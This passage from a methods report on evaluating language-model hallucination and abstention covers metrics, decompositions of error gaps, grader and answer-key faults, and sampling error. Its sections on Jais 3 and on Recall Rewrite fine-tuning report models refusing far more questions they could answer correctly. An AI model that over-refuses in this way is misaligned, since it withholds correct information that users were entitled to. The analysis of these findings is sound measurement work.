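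Even when a model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are correct, the model may not refuse sensibly. Pan and colleagues estimated Qwen3-32B's confidence in three ways on a mixed set of factual questions, and each had an AUROC above 0.91, but the model's Refusal Index on SimpleQA was only 0.34. The tests and scales differ, but a tester who wants to know how a model refuses should measure its refusals directly rather than infer them from its confidence.

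### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how often a model would still be wrong if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. "Coverage" is the attempt rate, and "risk" is the attempted-only error rate. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for an image classifier that was wrong on 29% of all pictures but only 6% of the half it was most confident about.

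They proposed the area under this curve as a summary. It equals the error rate averaged over all attempt rates, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it depends heavily on what the model knows. A model that ranks its answers perfectly makes errors only once it attempts more questions than it knows, and Geifman and colleagues show that its area is approximately

$$\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

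where *r* is the error rate when the model answers everything. It is 0.34 for S, which would get 70% wrong, and 0.05 for L, which would get 30% wrong. If confidence is random, the error rate is the same at every attempt rate and the area equals *r*, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of identifying molecules. So L would score 0.30 with completely useless confidence, which beats S's 0.34 with perfect confidence.

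Geifman and colleagues subtract the perfect area from the actual one and call the result the excess area. Every perfect ranking then scores zero, but the scores of imperfect rankings still depend on how much the model knows. Random confidence, for example, has an excess area of 0.36 for S and 0.25 for L. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) cites several works that found the same dependence on accuracy.

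A normalised version also divides by the distance between random and perfect:

$$\text{normalised area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{area}_{\text{perfect}}}{r - \text{area}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Perfect ranking now scores 0 and random ranking scores 1, whatever the model knows. The next table assumes that the confidence of S and L follows the bell curves used for *d*′.

| | S | L |
|---|---|---|
| Area with random confidence | 0.70 | 0.30 |
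| Actual area | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Area with perfect confidence | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Normalised area | 0.27 | 0.25 |

L's confidence is only slightly better than S's by normalised area, although it looks four times as good by raw area. S is slightly better by *d*′ and AUROC. Normalising fixes the ends of the scale, but a model's knowledge still has some effect on the values in between. A small difference in normalised area is therefore weak evidence about judgement when the models know very different amounts.

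The correction narrows the relative gap between two models in a published result. Asaria and colleagues report that using confidence reduced the area by 7% for the smallest Llama model and by 28% for the largest. The untrained models' error rates were 71% and 45%, so perfect ranking could have reduced the area by at most 51% and 73%. The larger model therefore achieved 38% of its possible reduction and the smaller one 14%, a ratio of about three to one rather than four to one.

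### Why the range of difficulty matters

All these measures fall when the questions are similar in difficulty, even if the model's judgement stays the same. Suppose a model knows exactly how likely it is to be right on every question. On one test, it has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. On another, the chances are 60% and 40%. On both tests, it would get half the questions right on average if it answered them all, and it declines the harder half.

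| | Chances of 90% and 10% | Chances of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| *d*′ | 2.56 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Refusal Index, as estimated | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The model's judgement is as good as it could be on both tests, but on the second, whether it gets a particular question right is mostly luck, which judgement can't predict. Luck should not affect the Refusal Index as defined, because the definition compares probabilities and the true correlation is 1 on both tests. But luck does affect the estimate, which uses only one graded answer per question.

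Tests that drop questions once they become easy are likely to have a narrow range for the strongest models. A low score on such a test doesn't show poor judgement and isn't comparable with a score from a test like TriviaQA. The range can also differ between two models on the same test, for example when most questions are far beyond a weak model but near the limit of a strong one. Using a set with many easy, medium and hard questions for each model reduces this problem.

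### The dispute over meta-*d*′

Psychologists have a measure that is meant to remove the effect of task performance from judgements of confidence. In a typical experiment, a person decides which of two kinds of picture appeared and then rates their confidence. The ordinary *d*′ measures how well the person tells the pictures apart. People who see the difference clearly also have more information for judging their own answers, so they would seem better at judging them even if they used that information no better than anyone else.

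Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the person gave. Dividing it by the actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the choice, and 0.5 means they reflect only half the sensitivity.

Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-*d*′ for AI systems whenever it applies. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks with two possible answers each, running at least 10,000 trials per model on each task. AUROC closely followed *d*′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's M-ratio was 0.86 for judging whether sentences were positive or negative and 0.87 for judging whether they came from speech or writing, so it used the information it had equally well on both tasks. It had less information on the second task, which lowered its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.73 and made its judgement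 look much worse.

Cacioli's July 2026 revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* argues that the method doesn't work for open-ended factual questions. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" doesn't present two alternatives to tell apart, so there is no ordinary *d*′ to divide by. Researchers can substitute "correct" and "incorrect" for the two alternatives, but *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which makes the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ close to 1 by construction. Any departure from 1 reflects curves of unequal width, not how well the model judges itself.

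Dai and Wang's definitions show how this can happen. Their *d*′ and meta-*d*′ both compare the share of right answers above a confidence threshold with the share of wrong answers above a threshold, and differ only in the thresholds they use.

The ratio can also be erratic in practice. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two numerical formats, one of them compressed. The M-ratio for arts questions went from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, although the subjects' order by AUROC didn't change. The *d*′ values were all below 1, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator is small and uncertain.

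The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest. Servajean and Servajean tested only two-way choices, and they acknowledge that relabelling open-ended answers may break the method's assumptions. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also notes that signal-detection methods usually need restricted answer formats or outside judgements of correctness. For the short factual questions used to compare hallucination rates, Cacioli's objection is convincing, and testers should avoid the M-ratio.

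### Information about correctness

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli uses a measure from information theory:

$$\text{metacognitive information} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

The denominator, entropy, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before we know the model's confidence. It is greatest, at one bit, when the model is right half the time. The numerator, mutual information, is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Their ratio is 0 if confidence is useless and 1 if it reveals every error. It is 0.53 for the model with 90% and 10% chances and 0.03 for the one with 60% and 40% chances, so this measure also depends on the range of difficulty.

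Cacioli gave four open models 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set based on real searches. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures, which control how random its word choice is, producing 224,000 answers in total. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in an answer and sorted it into eight levels. Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times and subtracted the amount that appeared by chance.

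These are the results after the revision corrected a fault in the automatic scoring:

| Model | Accuracy (TriviaQA) | AUROC (TriviaQA) | Information (TriviaQA) | Information (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.85 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.0% | 0.79 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.83 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7% | 0.76 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

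On TriviaQA, confidence removed 30% of the uncertainty for the base Llama model and 15% for Gemma. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. The correction weakened that pattern on TriviaQA, where the rank correlation went from −1.00 to −0.80, and removed it on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 is weak evidence of a general trade-off. The revision also says Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both datasets, but in its own figures Mistral's is the least informative on Natural Questions.

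The results within each model are more reliable. Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models, and Gemma's score ranged from 0.08 there to 0.28 on popular culture. A model's confidence can therefore be nearly useless in some subjects without this being visible in its overall score. Higher temperatures lowered every model's accuracy but barely changed how informative its confidence was, except for the base Llama model.

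On both datasets, metacognitive information ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, which is a simpler measure. Dividing by entropy also removes less of the effect of knowledge than it might seem to. S knows 30% of the answers and L knows 70%, but both shares have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so both models' scores are divided by the same number.

The measure is also unsuitable for models that only answer or decline. If the tester treats a refusal as low confidence and an answer as high confidence, the score is 0.20 for S and 0.15 for L. That gap partly reflects the models' different refusal thresholds, an effect that *d*′ and the Refusal Index are designed to exclude.

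## Dividing a difference between knowledge, caution and judgement

Model S gives wrong answers to 28% of all questions and Model L to 18%. Two differences produce this 10-point gap. S knows less than L, which widens the gap, but S also guesses on a smaller share of what it doesn't know, which narrows it. A tester who has estimated each model's knowledge coverage (*a*) can use simple arithmetic to calculate how many points each difference contributes.

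A model's overall error rate is the share of questions it doesn't know, *u* = 1 − *a*, times its guess rate, *g*. The gap between two models is then exactly

$$u_S g_S - u_L g_L = (u_S-u_L)\,\frac{g_S+g_L}{2} \;+\; (g_S-g_L)\,\frac{u_S+u_L}{2}$$

S lacks the answers to 70% of the questions and L lacks the answers to 30%. That 40-point difference, times the average guess rate of 50%, adds 20 points to S's error rate relative to L's. S's guess rate is 20 points lower than L's, and that difference, times the average share of missing answers, also 50%, subtracts 10 points.

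The formula uses averages because the size of each effect depends on the order of the steps. If S first acquired L's knowledge, its error rate would fall by 16 points, to 12%, and acquiring L's guess rate would then raise it by 6 points. If S acquired L's guess rate first, its error rate would rise by 14 points, to 42%, and acquiring L's knowledge would then lower it by 24 points. The formula averages each effect over the two orders. Demographers divide differences between death rates in the same way.

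The split can mislead when the questions one model doesn't know tend to be harder than those the other doesn't know. In the earlier example of a developer's old and new versions, the new version guessed more often on both familiar and obscure subjects, yet the overall error rate fell from 26% to 11.8%. The formula attributes 10.0 points of the drop to knowledge and 4.2 to less guessing. Calculated separately for familiar and obscure questions and then averaged, the split attributes a 17.8-point drop to knowledge and a 3.6-point rise to more guessing. Where there are enough questions, the tester should calculate the split separately at each level of difficulty.

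Even a careful split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. Teaching S everything L knows wouldn't necessarily change S's error rate by those 20 points, because the training might also change how readily S guesses.

### Caution and judgement

S's lower guess rate could come from greater caution or from better judgement about which questions to decline. The bell curves used for *d*′ can be used to divide the 10 points between these two causes. If S kept its own *d*′ of 1.53 but had L's criterion, its guess rate would rise from 40% to 57%. The remaining rise to L's 60% comes from L's slightly lower *d*′. By this calculation, caution accounts for 8.6 of the 10 points and judgement for 1.4.

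But this assumes that two models with equal criteria are equally cautious, and other definitions of equal caution are just as reasonable. The table shows the effect of each on S's error rate relative to L's, in percentage points.

| Equal caution means the same | Caution | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Guess rate | −10.0 | 0 |
| Criterion | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Over-refusal rate | −7.2 | −2.8 |

Caution is the largest part of the difference in all three rows, but the finding reverses if caution means the chance of being right that a model requires before it answers. The bell curves imply that S has about a 16% chance of being right on the questions it only just answers, while L has about a 38% chance, so L is stricter by this definition. If S also required a 38% chance, its guess rate would drop to 16% and its over-refusal rate would rise to 30%.

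L can be stricter than S and still guess more because it knows more. L is more likely to be right on a question it doubts than S is on a question that leaves it in the same relative doubt. The guessing part of the split therefore already includes some effect of knowledge. The criterion doesn't show this because it locates a model's threshold relative to that model's own right and wrong answers. Testers should report *d*′, the criterion and coverage side by side, and if they divide the guessing part, they should say which definition of caution they used.

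### Two published pairs

In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the gap in error rates comes almost entirely from a difference in guessing. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. Neither model's knowledge coverage is public, so the closest available split uses the share of responses that were not correct (78% and 76%) in place of the share of questions each model didn't know the answer to. Dividing the error rates by these shares gives guess rates of 33% and 99%. The difference in guessing adds 50.3 points to the gap in errors, and o4-mini's slightly higher accuracy subtracts 1.3, for a total of 49 points.

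That split assumes that gpt-5-thinking-mini knew none of the answers it declined to give. If answering those questions would have added correct answers equal to a tenth of all the questions, guessing accounts for 43.5 points of the difference and knowledge for 5.5. If it chose which questions to decline no better than at random, guessing accounts for 33 points and knowledge for 16. Guessing is therefore the larger part under any plausible assumption, but whether it is "nearly all of it" depends on the assumption. It is impossible to say how much of the guessing part is caution and how much is judgement, because o4-mini declined too few questions to show how well it chooses which to decline.

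The *KGHaluBench* pair is weaker evidence, even though it looks cleaner. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had the same match rate, 38.8%, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and abstained on 31.2%, while Gemma hallucinated on 58.7% and abstained on 2.5%. Because the match rates are equal, the formula assigns the whole 28.7-point gap to guessing. But if Llama's refusals were no better than random, it could have matched on up to 56% of questions by answering every question, and the gap would be about half knowledge and half guessing.

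The match is also a loose measure of knowledge. For the benchmark, a model must write an overview of about 200 words on a subject such as Robin Williams, including three specific facts. A response matches if its wording and meaning are close enough to the description. This filter agreed with human judges 79% of the time. In both models' matching responses, about half of the requested facts were wrong or missing.

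### Does longer reasoning add right answers?

We can't identify causes from pairs like these, because the models differ in many ways at once. Some very small models decline most questions, while others guess at nearly all of them, and Pan and colleagues found that a model's family predicted its Refusal Index better than its size did. Neither result shows which part of training matters. Changing one thing about a single model is more informative.

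In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without search, on three sets of questions, including 800 from SimpleQA. They varied how long the models reasoned. They told most models to answer only when sure, but left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined over 80% of questions when given it.

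Longer thinking seldom produced more correct answers. o4-mini's reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. Errors on SimpleQA often rose, by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for the open model gpt-oss-20b. They fell by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

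To find out where the changes came from, Zhao and colleagues followed individual questions from one effort level to another. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made at high effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided by thinking longer, 93% became refusals and 7% became right answers. They conclude that most of the change comes from the models' willingness to answer.

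There is good evidence that the models' knowledge stayed the same. A further run without the instruction to abstain was closer to forced answering. In that run, o3-mini got more than 70% of the questions wrong, and neither its accuracy nor GPT-5's changed much with longer thinking.

It is less clear whether judgement changed. Suppose S became more willing to answer and gave 100 more wrong answers on its 1,000 questions. If its judgement were unchanged, it would also give about 15 more right answers. If it gave no more right answers, its *d*′ would have fallen from 1.53 to 1.17. On a sample of 800 questions, these two cases differ by 12 right answers, a gap that chance could easily hide. Flat accuracy could therefore mean that only willingness changed, or that judgement also got worse.

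The written reasoning gives some evidence of worse judgement. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details on the way to a wrong answer. Wrong final answers on SimpleQA also first appeared 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. Some of that shift is due to longer reasoning, since an answer that appears after the same number of words is then a smaller fraction of the way through. The analysis also covers only wrong answers, so it can't show whether confidence grows more for wrong answers than for right ones, as it would have to if judgement got worse.

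Zhao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the flat accuracy. Thinking longer only reprocesses what a trained model already contains. If *I* is the information the model holds about an answer, and *m* possible answers are equally likely, then however long it thinks,

$$\Pr(\text{not right}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I+\log 2}{\log m}$$

For a birthday the model knows nothing about, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so it must fail to give the right answer at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. Abstentions count as failures, so the bound limits how often the model is right but doesn't determine whether it guesses or declines to answer. Zhao and colleagues say that the changes in answering are an observation and don't follow from the theory.

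Turning thinking on has larger effects than lengthening it. The table shows the two-part split of their SimpleQA results with thinking off or at its minimum, and at a low setting. The non-correct share again stands in for the unknown share.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Change in errors from knowledge | Change in errors from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | −6.0 | −3.6 |
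| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | −5.3 | −36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | −4.7 | +23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | +0.3 | −47.4 |

GPT-5 attempted more questions with thinking on and still made fewer errors, which a change in willingness alone can't produce. It probably recalled more, as Calderon and colleagues also found when they let GPT-5 reason. Qwen3-8B knew no more with thinking on but guessed less. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead answered more often, declining 58% of the questions with thinking off and about 30% with thinking on. Some of its remaining refusals reflect neither caution nor a lack of knowledge, because at this small thinking budget the model often ran out of room in the middle of its reasoning and answered "I don't know".

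Extra computation can also reduce guessing, depending on how the tester uses it. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and took a majority vote, errors fell for all five models they tested. For Qwen3-8B, 97% of the errors that disappeared on SimpleQA became refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% became right answers.

### Jais 3: more thinking, fewer answers

Unlike most of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the *Jais 3* models decline to answer far more often when they think longer. The report gives each model's F-score and abstention share at two levels of effort. For the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the following counts on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified reproduce both published figures.

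| Thinking effort | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Abstentions among non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 134 | 861 | 5 | 13.4 | 0.6% |
| High | 30 | 63 | 907 | 5.5 | 93.5% |

The low-effort run is almost a forced-answer run, so it gives an estimate of how much the model knows, about 13% of the test. If the model still knew those 134 answers at high effort, it withheld 104 of them, an over-refusal rate of 78%. Its guess rate fell from 99% to 7%, so nearly all the change is in its willingness to answer. The *d*′ at high effort is about 0.7, so the refusals track errors only weakly. If longer thinking also let the model recall more, it withheld even more right answers and its judgement was worse than this *d*′ indicates.

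*Jais 3* plots knowledge as the F-score, and the same model scores more than twice as high at low effort as at high effort. Its knowledge is still low by any reading. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model of similar size, got about 55% right and 44% wrong at high effort. If we take Jais's coverage to be 13%, Qwen's greater knowledge lowers its error rate by about 22 points relative to Jais, while its greater guessing raises it by about 59 points.

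Both runs use the same trained model, so the comparison is good evidence that effort changes how often Jais 3 answers. It can't show what in the training made the model so cautious at high effort, and the developers say they did not isolate the cause. The caution may come from the family of open models they built Jais 3 on. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the post-training of the 375-billion-parameter version included reinforcement learning for "instruction following with abstention". The caution may also come from the data added later, which includes examples of an agent searching Wikipedia for answers the model had previously got wrong. Running the base models on the same questions would help to separate these two possible causes, but the factuality comparison in *Jais 3* doesn't include the base models.

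### Fine-tuning only on what a model knows

*Stick to What You Know* comes closer to isolating a cause in training. Developers commonly teach a model to follow instructions by training it to imitate sample answers. If those answers contain facts the model never learned, imitating them may teach it to state things it doesn't know. The researchers tested this with the base version of Qwen3-4B and about 3,500 prompts with human-written answers.

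Their main method, Recall Rewrite, breaks each sample answer into separate claims. Another model writes five questions about every factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The other model then rewrote the answers without the 21% of factual claims that failed this test, turning 302 answers into refusals because too little was left.

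The model refused 4 of 500 requests for a biography after ordinary fine-tuning and 252 after Recall Rewrite. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims supported by Wikipedia rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The paper's headline factuality score rose from 34 to 76, partly because the score counts a refusal as fully supported. The researchers attribute the gain to a more conservative policy.

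A controlled experiment shows that the content of the training answers affects this policy. The researchers kept the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the mix of known and unknown claims in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused (of 500) | Supported claims when answering |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
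| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The 302 sample refusals had almost no effect while the sample answers still contained unknown facts, but they did matter once those facts were removed. In another run with Recall Rewrite's usual filter, cutting the sample refusals to 100 reduced the number of refused biographies from 252 to 66. This is the strongest causal evidence in the three studies, although it covers one base model and one dataset, and the answers with only unknown claims were also shorter.

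This result is evidence about caution, but the case for better judgement is mixed. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 252 people. The ordinary model described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. The Recall Rewrite model's refusals on a broader set of topics were less well placed. It refused 55 of 500, including the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct.

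The paper reports better F-scores for refusals on all three parts of UnknownBench. The published precision and recall can also be used to calculate the refusal rate on each kind of question, and those rates give *d*′.

| Part of UnknownBench | Ordinary: refused unanswerable / answerable | *d*′ | Recall Rewrite: refused unanswerable / answerable | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% / 12% | 1.37 | 64% / 23% | 1.12 |
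| Invented concepts | 44% / 12% | 1.04 | 66% / 27% | 1.05 |
| Real queries with an invented word | 51% / 24% | 0.72 | 79% / 47% | 0.88 |

The model became more cautious on every part, but its ability to separate the two kinds of question fell on one, rose on another and stayed the same on the third. The average *d*′ is about 1.0 for both models, so the higher F-scores come mostly from refusing more often.

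Judgement on the biographies could still have improved, because unanswerable questions are a poor substitute for real gaps in knowledge. Testing this would require making the ordinary model equally cautious, for instance by prompting it until it also refused to write about 250 of the biographies, and checking whether those were the ones it would have got wrong.

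## Checking for grading errors and small samples

The calculations so far assume that the grader's counts are correct. But some reference answers are wrong, and a grader may misgrade one model's answers more often than another's. Even in a test of several thousand questions, only a few hundred may provide evidence about guessing. Any of these problems can make two models that behave alike look different, whichever metric the tester uses.

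### Wrong answer keys

If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the grader marks the correct answer wrong. A strong model makes few real errors, so wrong reference answers account for a large share of its apparent errors. Suppose 3% of the reference answers on a 1,000-question test are wrong. One model knows the answers to 90% of the other questions, and a second knows 30%. Both answer every question they know and guess on 30% of those they don't. They also answer every question whose reference answer is wrong.

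| | Knows 90% | Knows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a faulty key | 30 | 30 |
| Other questions it doesn't know | 97 | 679 |
| Responses not marked correct | 127 | 709 |
| Share of those due to faulty keys | 24% | 4% |
| Responses marked wrong | 59 | 234 |
| Measured non-correct hallucination rate | 47% | 33% |

The models guess equally often, but their measured rates differ by 14 points. The gap is still 14 points (45% against 31%) if the models treat the faulty questions like any others and decline some of them.

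If a tester knows the share of questions with faulty keys, *ε*, and the model answered all of them, subtracting that share from both parts of the rate removes the distortion:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{W-\varepsilon}{W+A-\varepsilon}$$

*W* is the share of questions marked wrong, and *A* is the share declined or answered partly correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% on AA-Omniscience would drop to 55% if 1% of the answer keys were wrong, and to 50% if 3% were.

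The 3% figure comes from Wei and colleagues' check of SimpleQA. A third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were actually right, and 13 were the person's own mistakes. The remaining 28, about 3% of the sample, were due to faults in the questions. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't say whether it meant driving or flying distance. Others had conflicting sources or two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. The check would miss a false answer that all three people had found in the same source.

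A wrong answer key can also raise the score of a model that has learned the same mistake. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten older machine-learning tests and found that larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models, but did worse than them on the same items once people had corrected the labels. With slightly more label errors, the less accurate model would have scored higher.

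A developer also can't assume that a strong model's last few errors all come from errors in the answer key. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found real model failures among the remaining errors on tests that researchers had set aside as solved.

A tester can check the answer keys by looking up the answers to a random sample of the questions each model was marked wrong on. It also helps to check questions on which models from several developers agree with each other but not with the key. When a key is wrong, the tester should correct it and regrade every model, because correcting only the strong model's results would favour that model.

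### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

*SimpleQA Verified* kept 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions, but most of those it dropped were not faulty. It removed 1,231 questions that shared a source with another question and 431 that closely resembled another. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. It removed another 809 because their source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, and 637 to balance topics and answer types.

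The developers then checked the remaining 1,218 questions against the original sources and the answers of models with search tools. They corrected some answer keys, removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting answers, and removed 44 more whose numerical answers differed too much between sources. The 145 removed questions were 12% of the set, four times the original estimate of faults. The criteria were broader this time, but the earlier selection of questions probably also raised the figure. When choosing between similar questions, the developers had preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and faulty questions are more common among those.

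They also relaxed the grading of numbers. The old rule required a match to the last significant figure, so an answer of 8,333 for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was marked wrong because the correct answer was listed as 8,282. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still need an exact match, while answers for very large quantities may be off by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. Removing the easiest questions then lowered it to 55.6.

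The new set changed the order of some models. With the same grader on both sets, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 23.1 to o4-mini's 20.5 on the original, but 18.7 to o4-mini's 23.4 on the new one. The way questions were selected, rather than the better answer keys, may explain the change. The three models that scored significantly lower on the new set were GPT-4o, which had helped select the difficult questions, and two Claude models, whose developer also made another of the selectors. Selecting questions that a model got wrong lowers its score and may lower the scores of other models from the same developer.

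### Graders that misread one model more than another

Cacioli's study of four open models shows how a grader can create a finding. Its first scorer accepted an answer only if it matched a stored form of the right answer exactly or had nearly the same spelling. If the stored answer is "Paris", that rule rejects "The capital of France is Paris." Some models wrote much longer answers than others, so the scorer marked more of their right answers wrong.

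A comparison with 1,200 human judgements showed that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli added a rule that accepts any answer containing a stored form of the correct answer word for word. Agreement with the human judges rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but with a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

With the new scorer, every model's accuracy rose by between 2.7 and 13.3 points, and the models' order changed. Mistral gained the most. It had been the least accurate model with the most informative confidence, and it now ranked third-highest of four on both measures. The reported trade-off between accuracy and informative confidence had depended heavily on Mistral, and Cacioli withdrew it. In a further check of 630 responses, 18.4% of the answers the new scorer rejected were correct, and this share varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

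Even a grader that is equally strict with every model can distort a comparison. If a grader marked a tenth of all right answers as wrong, Model S's non-correct rate would rise from 38% to 41%, and Model L's from 54% to 61%. Model L's rate rises more because it has more right answers to misgrade.

Language models grade answers more accurately than simple matching rules, but the software that runs them can still introduce errors. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested seven language models as graders on 330 cases whose correct grades were known in advance. Six made no mistakes and the other scored at least 96.7%, while a rule-based program scored 63.3%. An audit in the same study found that some grades used only the first 2,000 characters of an answer. This would lower the score of a model that reasons at length and answers at the end, however accurate the grader.

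An automatic grader that agrees closely with people may still favor long answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' requests, planted such a preference in simulated data. The usual checks of consistency and agreement missed it, but it showed up when the tutorial subtracted the human score from the automatic one and tested whether the difference grew with length. Someone testing factual answers can run the same check on right-or-wrong grades.

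Wei and colleagues read 100 responses of each grade and disagreed with SimpleQA's grader on only two of the 300. That is reassuring about the grader in general, but a comparison needs a sample like this from each model, because a pooled sample can hide a problem with the grading of one model's responses. The readers shouldn't see the automatic grade or the model's name. More than one person should read each response, because people also disagree with each other. In *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well models judge their own abilities, all five raters agreed on 85.5% of 600 items.

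To find unclear grading rules with less work, *SimpleQA Verified* had the grader mark each response ten times with its randomness turned up, then examined the responses with the most inconsistent grades. This can't reveal a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### Answers that don't fit the grades

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is lower when an answer is graded partly correct than when it is graded correct, because partly correct answers count in the denominator but not as errors, while correct answers count in neither. Suppose 20 of L's 180 wrong answers were nearly right. L's rate is 54% if the grader marks them wrong, 51% if it marks them correct and 48% if it marks them partly correct. The difference between a partly correct answer and a wrong one can also be small. The grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues published treats "28.1 million" as partly correct when the key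 is 28, but it treats "1.5" as wrong when the key is version 1.5.0 of a program.

Tests grade hedged answers differently. The original SimpleQA marks a response wrong if it names a wrong person alongside the right one. *SimpleQA Verified* counts a list of candidates as not attempted unless the model settles on one, so that listing guesses gains nothing. The AA-Omniscience prompt also counts a response as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know who proposed an idea but offers two possible names. A model that often lists candidates will therefore appear to hallucinate more under the original SimpleQA rule than under the other two. Testers can label partial and hedged answers separately and calculate the rates twice, counting these answers first as wrong and then as not attempted. If the order of two models depends on this choice, the models differ in how they phrase their answers and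 may not differ in anything else.

Some refusals have nothing to do with knowledge. A safety filter may block a question about medicines or weapons, and a technical fault may produce an empty response, which AA-Omniscience counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times and considers the effect of blocked questions on its scores too small to matter, but it would matter for a model with an aggressive filter. If a filter blocked a random 5% of questions, L's non-correct rate would fall from 54% to 46%, even though L handled the remaining questions as before. Testers should read a sample of refusals and sort them by reason. The simplest solution is to exclude from both models' results any question that a filter blocked for either model.

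### How far chance can move a rate

A hallucination rate has a larger margin of error than the size of the test suggests. The standard error of a rate *r* measured on *n* responses is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For the non-correct rate, *n* is the number of responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% accuracy, has about 630 such responses on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1, so its rate of 57% has a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% interval from about 53% to 61%. The share of all questions it got wrong, 12%, has a standard error of only 0.6 points because the denominator is all 3,000 questions. On the 600 questions of the test's first public subset, a model with the same rates would have had 126 non-correct responses and a standard error of 4.4 points for the non-correct rate.

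Running the same questions again doesn't measure this error, which is how much the score would change with another equally good set of questions. For Fable's net score of 67, it is about 1.2 points. Jackson and colleagues justified testing each model once by repeating the test ten times with several models, whose net scores had a standard deviation below 0.005. (This presumably means half a point on the published scale of −100 to 100, since a single changed answer moves the score by more than 0.01.) Those repeats measure only how much a model's answers vary on one set of questions.

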